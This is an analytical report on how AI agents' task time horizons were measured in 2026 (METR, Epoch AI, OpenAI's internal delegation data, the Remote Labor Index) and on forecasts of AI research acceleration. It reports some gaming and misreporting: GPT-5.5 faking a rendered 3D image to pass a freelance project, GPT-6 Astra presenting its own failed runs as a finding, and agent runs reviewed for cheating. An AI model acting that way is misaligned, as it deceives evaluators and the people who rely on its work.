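|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +55% |
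| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

Older models did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, and newer models did better, which makes progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones.

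Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 172 days on the old tasks and every 151 days on the new ones, which gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

Over short periods, the choice of tasks can determine whether growth looks faster or slower than forecast. Greenblatt forecast that the horizon would double every 170 days. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it grew much faster than that on the old tasks, but on the new tasks it grew by only half, a rate of one doubling every 188 days.

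METR also began running its tests on Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software.

### Claude Opus 4.6 near the top of the test

On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

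The interval is so wide because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to show what the model couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The upper end of its horizon therefore depended on its results on about 15 tasks, most with estimated lengths.

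An invented test shows how sensitive such an estimate is. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and that success falls with length at METR's usual rate (b = 0.86). Solving METR's formula for the horizon gives

h = t × (S / (1 − S))^(1/b)

where t is 16 hours and S is the share of these tasks that the agent solves.

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
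|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 16 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 26 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 57 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 206 hours |
| 20 of 20 | no upper limit |

Solving 12 tasks instead of 10 adds ten hours to the horizon, while solving 18 instead of 15 adds nearly 150 hours. If two or three of the tasks are unusually easy for AI, or take people less time than METR thinks, the estimate can be several times too high. The top of METR's interval is so high because some of its random samples of tasks leave out most of the failures.

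Shorter tasks can't make up for this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, puts Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at 98% on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and 94% on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. A model that does so well on the longer tasks was bound to do well on the shorter ones, so those 82 tasks add almost no information. The post recommends tasks of 16 hours to five days and asks why METR hadn't already built them, since it had the money. But such tasks are expensive to time. At the $144 an hour that METR used as an engineer's pay in 2025, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $5,760, and many attempts at METR's longest tasks failed.

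The uncertainty makes it impossible to say how fast models improved that winter. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. If its true horizon was 12 hours, the horizon had doubled about every nine weeks. If it was 66 hours, the horizon had doubled every three weeks, and if it was 5.3 hours, it hadn't grown at all. These figures don't account for the uncertainty in the earlier model's horizon.

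By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could determine only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*. When METR added that result in May, it warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lee had already suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

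METR never published a time horizon for some models. Over the summer, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, because METR runs each task six times and has people review any runs that may have involved cheating. Its chart is therefore an incomplete record of the best models, especially for the spring and summer of 2026.

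### Cotra's forecast and her reversal

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report tied the cost of training to the length of tasks, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up recently. That median implies a doubling every five to six months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had in 2025, it would reach about 48 hours. This was above her 80th percentile, so she thought the 2025 pace was unlikely to continue.

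On 5 March, after seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also doubted that task length would remain meaningful at that scale. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and one that takes several working years nearly always has to be divided. She compared many such projects to a school test with 100 questions, which is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. If she is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could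 make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

Lifland argued in 2025 that very long projects require few new skills. Cotra argues that a 100-year project may not need an agent with a 100-year horizon. She expected that dividing up the project probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needs that understanding might take two months.

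One of her colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task by how long a large team of people would need to finish it. By that measure, a task that can be divided perfectly counts as short no matter how much work it contains. The proposal is consistent with METR's existing rule for work that is easy to divide, but it would be harder to apply because METR would have to time teams.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

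Cotra changed her mind partly because teams of agents had built a browser and a compiler by February. She thought agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on "extremely well-specified" software tasks like these.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI released in April, tests work of this kind. Agents have to rebuild existing programs, including one of 16,000 lines.

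An agent gets unusual help when it recreates a program that already exists. The original's behaviour settles almost every question about what the new version should do, so nobody has to decide which features to include or guess what a customer meant. The agent's version can also be compared with the original piece by piece, which can reveal errors early. If the original is public, the model may have seen its code in training. A high score on MirrorCode would therefore be good evidence that an agent can keep a large program consistent, but weak evidence that it could have designed the program.

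If Cotra is right that agents had a horizon of more than 100 hours on well-specified work when their horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, no single horizon applies to all software work. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs but leave more for the agent to work out than a rebuild does, and an employer's instructions usually leave even more.

### The November update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a second new set of tasks, TH2. It adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

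*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both press accounts compare this with a doubling time of four months on the original chart, but that was the pace of more recent models. The headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

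The two new figures agree with METR's older results. The horizon grew from 59 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. METR's trend of doubling every seven months would have reached 40 hours in the spring of 2028, about a year and a half later. Even doubling every four months would have taken until about the end of 2026.

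The working-week figure is less certain than the doubling time. Faisal gives no interval for it and reports that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. If the interval is proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 on the January tasks, it runs from about 21 to 91 hours. A consistent error in the estimated times would also shift the horizon, and the interval would not reflect that error.

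An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a week-long task only about half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it would complete four times in five, would be much shorter. In METR's 2025 results, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would be eight hours for this agent. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14 to one. At that ratio, the agent's 80% horizon would be about three hours.

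The November figure is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and less than half of her guess in March. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since September, it will be near 80 hours at the end of the year. Her March forecast would then be somewhat too high and her January forecast much too low. But neither forecast was about the TH2 tasks, and an interval of 21 to 91 hours is too wide to confirm the small difference from her March forecast.

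### Work that no program can grade

METR also tested models on judgment tasks, which experts have to grade because no automatic test can score them. It had begun using open-ended tests by September, when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. In one test, called Sunlight, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

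In one of the November tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is realistic AI research of the kind METR's staff do in their jobs. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The press accounts of how well the models designed evaluations are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to the summary at the top of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar, which contradicts the article's own rating of Claude Opus 5.5.

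The first two statements can both be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use in its own work. On that reading, the models improved from clearly inadequate to roughly acceptable within a year but had not yet produced a design METR wanted. That would be progress, though nobody can convert it into a doubling time. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

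Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them. The results matter for forecasts because choosing what to study is a large part of research. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may be able to run a week-long experiment but judge poorly whether it is worth running.

### Why progress sped up

By METR's measure, horizons now double about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and early 2025. The change in tasks explains part of the difference between published figures, but not most of it, because on the original tasks alone the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, compared with 196 over the whole period.

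In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures of progress. The first is METR's horizon on the January tasks. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

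For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early models only, checked how far off the curve's predictions were for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. It then removed individual models to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

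Progress had sped up since 2023 on all of the four measures except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in 2024. They brought a single jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, while superexponential growth of the kind in AI 2027 would mean that it keeps speeding up. Epoch AI's results slightly favour a single speed-up, but several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from this test whether the doubling time is steady at four months or still shrinking.

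Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the switch. Developers began using much more of it around the time reasoning models appeared, and it is best suited to programming and mathematics, which dominate the three measures that sped up. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a set-up that recent training hasn't focused on. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks also support this explanation.

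That evidence has weaknesses. Developers also started letting models think for longer in the same few months, and Epoch AI can't separate the two effects. It had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration on that benchmark.

If reinforcement learning is the cause, the faster pace might not last. Developers can increase this training tenfold within a year while it uses a small share of their computing power, but not once it uses a large share. Some observers therefore expected the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

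The other main explanation is that AI helps with AI research. This can't account for the acceleration in 2024, when AI models were far less useful to researchers. Even in 2025, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools boosted AI progress by only 3 to 30%. AI's help could explain a second acceleration, which METR's November study of Anthropic suggests has happened. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

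METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. METR assigned the model at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured outcome, so it provides little evidence about choosing research questions. A laboratory's overall progress also depends on how much computing power it has for experiments.

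Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI research could become self-accelerating, thinks part of the recent speed-up comes from reinforcement learning having made progress easier and part from AI doing more of the research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He argues that anyone who attributes less of the speed-up to AI's labour has to conclude that ordinary research effort has become more productive.

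METR's horizons don't clearly show a second acceleration. On the January tasks, the horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of 40 hours, it doubled about every 100 days. If the pace had doubled in November 2025, the horizon would have passed 200 hours by September 2026. The comparison combines two sets of tasks and relies on a rounded figure, so it can't rule out a modest speed-up, but a doubled pace should have been visible.

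## What agents finished in real workplaces in 2025 and 2026

METR's working-week horizon comes from well-defined tasks, most of which a program can score. In ordinary jobs, instructions leave a lot out and a colleague has to accept the result. Agents completed far less of such work without help.

### Developers on their own code

The first strong evidence of a gap came from a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval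 2 to 39%).

The trial tested people with an assistant, so it doesn't give a success rate for agents. But its result is consistent with METR's small check on its own code, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon corresponded to only three to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. Such a model can't finish a two-hour task in code the developer knows well, and the developer loses time reading and repairing its attempts. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

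METR started a second trial in August 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it had to change the design. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial would understate the benefit. Other developers ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how long each task had taken.

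The raw results had nevertheless reversed. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both intervals included zero. METR's later pilot on speeding up a training program avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI.

METR also checked whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. They would have accepted only about two-thirds of the original human fixes, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, because the fixes broke other code, did not address the issue or were badly written. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark writes a usable fix for about 40% of the issues. The study was harsher than normal code review in one way, because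 the agents did not get the comments and second attempt that human contributors usually get.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, among tasks in METR's original paper that take a person at least a minute, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. It argues that METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself considered those messier tasks closer to real work.

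### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

The most detailed workplace data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), which covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

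The success rate also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

OpenAI described the method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, because nobody timed people on these tasks. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a third of the outcomes were uncertain, for example, a reported success rate of 46% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. OpenAI used an updated version of the method to compare March and October.

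People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report, so counting only tasks completed without intervention leaves out most of the successes. A researcher who corrects an agent once during a six-hour job may still save most of the day, but the 2024 forecasts were for agents that wouldn't need the correction.

This distinction also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed or needed help with about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person most of a day.

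OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would affect the trend. For example, if monitoring jobs, which succeed 79% of the time, grew from a fifth of all tasks in one month to two-fifths in another, and the rest were coding jobs, which succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This would happen if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of them.

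But people also hand over harder work as agents get better. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the success rates show. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks.

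OpenAI's researchers found the agents useful. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

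The success rates don't measure work that nobody can delegate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to put into instructions. If he is right, agents could complete 100% of delegated tasks and the overall pace would still depend on people. He cites software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which ship somewhat faster, but he sees no clear improvement for users. He made the argument about a chart from Anthropic, but it applies equally to OpenAI's figures.

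### Naam's 80% horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's report, argues against forecasts based on METR's chart, using data from that report and workplace figures from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon in real work is about 9 to 16 minutes, with Google's figure at the lower end. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the original AI 2027 scenario exceeds both figures by a factor of more than 110.

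His argument first turns success rates into a horizon. OpenAI's two length bands are enough to show roughly how that works. The middle of each band, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. METR's curve says that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^b, so for October

odds at 2.8 hours = 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85

odds at 5.7 hours = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

2^b = 0.85 / 0.54 = 1.58, so b = 0.66

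50% horizon = 2.8 × 0.85^(1/b) = 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2 × 4^(−1/b) = 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

The same calculation for March gives the other column of the table.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

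The 16-minute result matches the top of Naam's range, but it is fragile. Every task in these two bands takes at least two hours, so the estimate relies on extending the curve to far shorter tasks. With METR's usual slope of 0.86, the same success rates would give an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The table also shows slow growth, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, with a doubling time of five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November results but faster than the seven-month trend of 2025. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and held down the 80% horizon. With only two bands and a changing mix of tasks, neither growth rate is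 very reliable, and the data don't show that progress on real work is slow.

The way METR designs its tests is a reason to expect some difference in pace, though. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR wrote that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A test built that way contains many tasks that are about to become possible. An employer's tasks aren't chosen this way, so they can include some that agents could do long ago and some that they won't manage for many years.

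METR has not measured every new model, so for the other side of the comparison Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate METR horizons. Using models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, one can estimate how the horizon grows with the score, and then estimate a horizon for a model that has only a score. This conversion gives the OpenAI and Google models 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours, calculated by multiplying Naam's ratios by his real-work horizons.

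In METR's November results, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of three to eight hours, so the converted figures are at the high end but not absurd. If the true 80% horizon is three hours, real-work horizons are 11 to 20 times shorter, rather than 33 to 41.

Naam's most dramatic comparison is much weaker. He converts the best ECI score on 1 September into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. At METR's usual slope, a model with that 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of about 134 hours, more than three times what METR found for GPT-6 Astra. Both horizons exceed METR's 16-hour limit for its January tasks, so there is little evidence for the conversion.

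Naam answers the objection that ECI is a poor guide to performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The general score therefore probably overstates Astra's horizon. But the gap remains without ECI, because METR's 40 hours is 18 times the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in the table.

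Errors in METR's human times are also too small to explain the gap, since ErnestScribbler estimated their effect at a factor of 2.3. OpenAI's estimated times could be wrong too, but to explain the gap, the two sets of errors would have to be large and in opposite directions. The ratio may still exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult. If the same is true of real work, a small improvement could raise an 80% horizon from ten minutes to half an hour.

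Even if Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data, that doesn't explain the gap, because the 40-hour horizon belongs to an OpenAI model. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The figure can't be converted into a horizon, because Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he is right that this leaves the question open for Anthropic.

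The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or drop a request halfway through, and no agent can succeed at those. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon would be 4.1 hours, still only a tenth of METR's figure. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, where a few certain failures lower the horizon most, and less of it at 50%.

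Naam's title is too strong, since the mistake is reading METR's chart as a chart of work in general. Agents' horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI seem to be ten to 30 times shorter than on METR's tasks, and on October's curve an agent would complete only about one week-long task in eight without help. If the 50% horizon on these tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working week in the middle of 2028. In March 2025, METR's trend of doubling every seven months gave nearly the same date for its own, much tidier tasks.

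### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI avoids the problem of impossible tasks by testing models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. Models have to gather the background information and use the tools themselves, and staff grade the output by the criteria they would use for a colleague's work.

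Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The criteria the agents met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

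One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why such work is hard to accept without checking it. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had finished and produced a report would have passed it. Claude Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but crammed so much into its chart that the point was lost, while a human designer made a simple chart.

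A second round in November covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. In October, the models had done better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. METR found a similar difference between tasks that a program can score and judgment tasks.

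"None" is partly a result of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always fail the ones that are left. The share of the original tasks that staff have handed over to models would be a better measure of progress.

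The collection is also small and comes from one research institute, whose employees set the standard. Still, the trial supports part of Naam's argument without depending on estimated task lengths or an AI judge.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of jobs. Its 240 projects, all of which professionals had completed for pay, include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of about 29, so these are among the longest tasks in any test of agents. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

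When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of its projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The best rate rose more than sixfold in eight months.

Some of that rise comes from a better scaffold. According to The Decoder, the agents now work on a virtual Linux machine with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models, and have up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticises the result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had this scaffold, so it can't explain why Fable 5 did nearly twice as well.

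People have to do the grading because an AI judge would miss some failures. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked the rendered image of a 3D design, and an evaluator could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry. OpenAI's workplace figures rely on an AI judge, so similar deceptions could have inflated them, although a researcher who uses the result has a good chance of noticing.

The index can be roughly converted to the same scale as the other results. If every project took the median 11.5 hours and success fell with length at METR's usual rate, an automation rate of 15.8% would correspond to a 50% horizon of about one hour and 40 minutes. The conversion is imprecise because the real projects vary widely in length and many depend on seeing and handling graphics, which agents do worse than code. But the result is close to the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's research tasks, and less than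 a twentieth of the 40 hours from METR's.

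## Forecasts as they stood at the end of 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier, some by a year or more, although agents still needed a lot of help with ordinary research work. The forecasters were reacting to new evidence that Anthropic was improving its models much faster than before, and that the models were doing a good part of that work.

### What the companies predicted

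In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or between January 2027 and January 2028. As with his 2024 estimate, he said this was possible but not how likely it was. Anthropic's official forecast of March 2025, for late 2026 or early 2027, is more definite, and its deadline comes first. Redwood Research gave that forecast around a 6% chance of coming true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had included earlier milestones that people could check.

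In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to build a "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information attributes both dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The intern is meant to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a researcher that would handle entire projects on its own, and Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. OpenAI itself describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. It hasn't said how good the research must be, or how much supervision the system can have, for the target to count as met.

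OpenAI supported its claim to have reached the first target mostly with usage figures. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though the company also had more computing power.

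eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. They are also weak evidence that an agent can do the tasks of a few days that OpenAI's definition of an intern includes.

The most telling figure for the 2028 target is the share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI sorted that output by type of research work, and planning's share had hardly changed and was still minimal in August. An AI that sets its own research questions would have to do a great deal of planning, and OpenAI had 18 months left to build one.

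### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the study that changed most of the forecasts, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

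The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Most of these fitted the data about equally well, and the resulting estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

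METR then guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work.

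The 80% figure matters most for forecasts and is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One point in the result's favour is that it went against what METR's staff had expected, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

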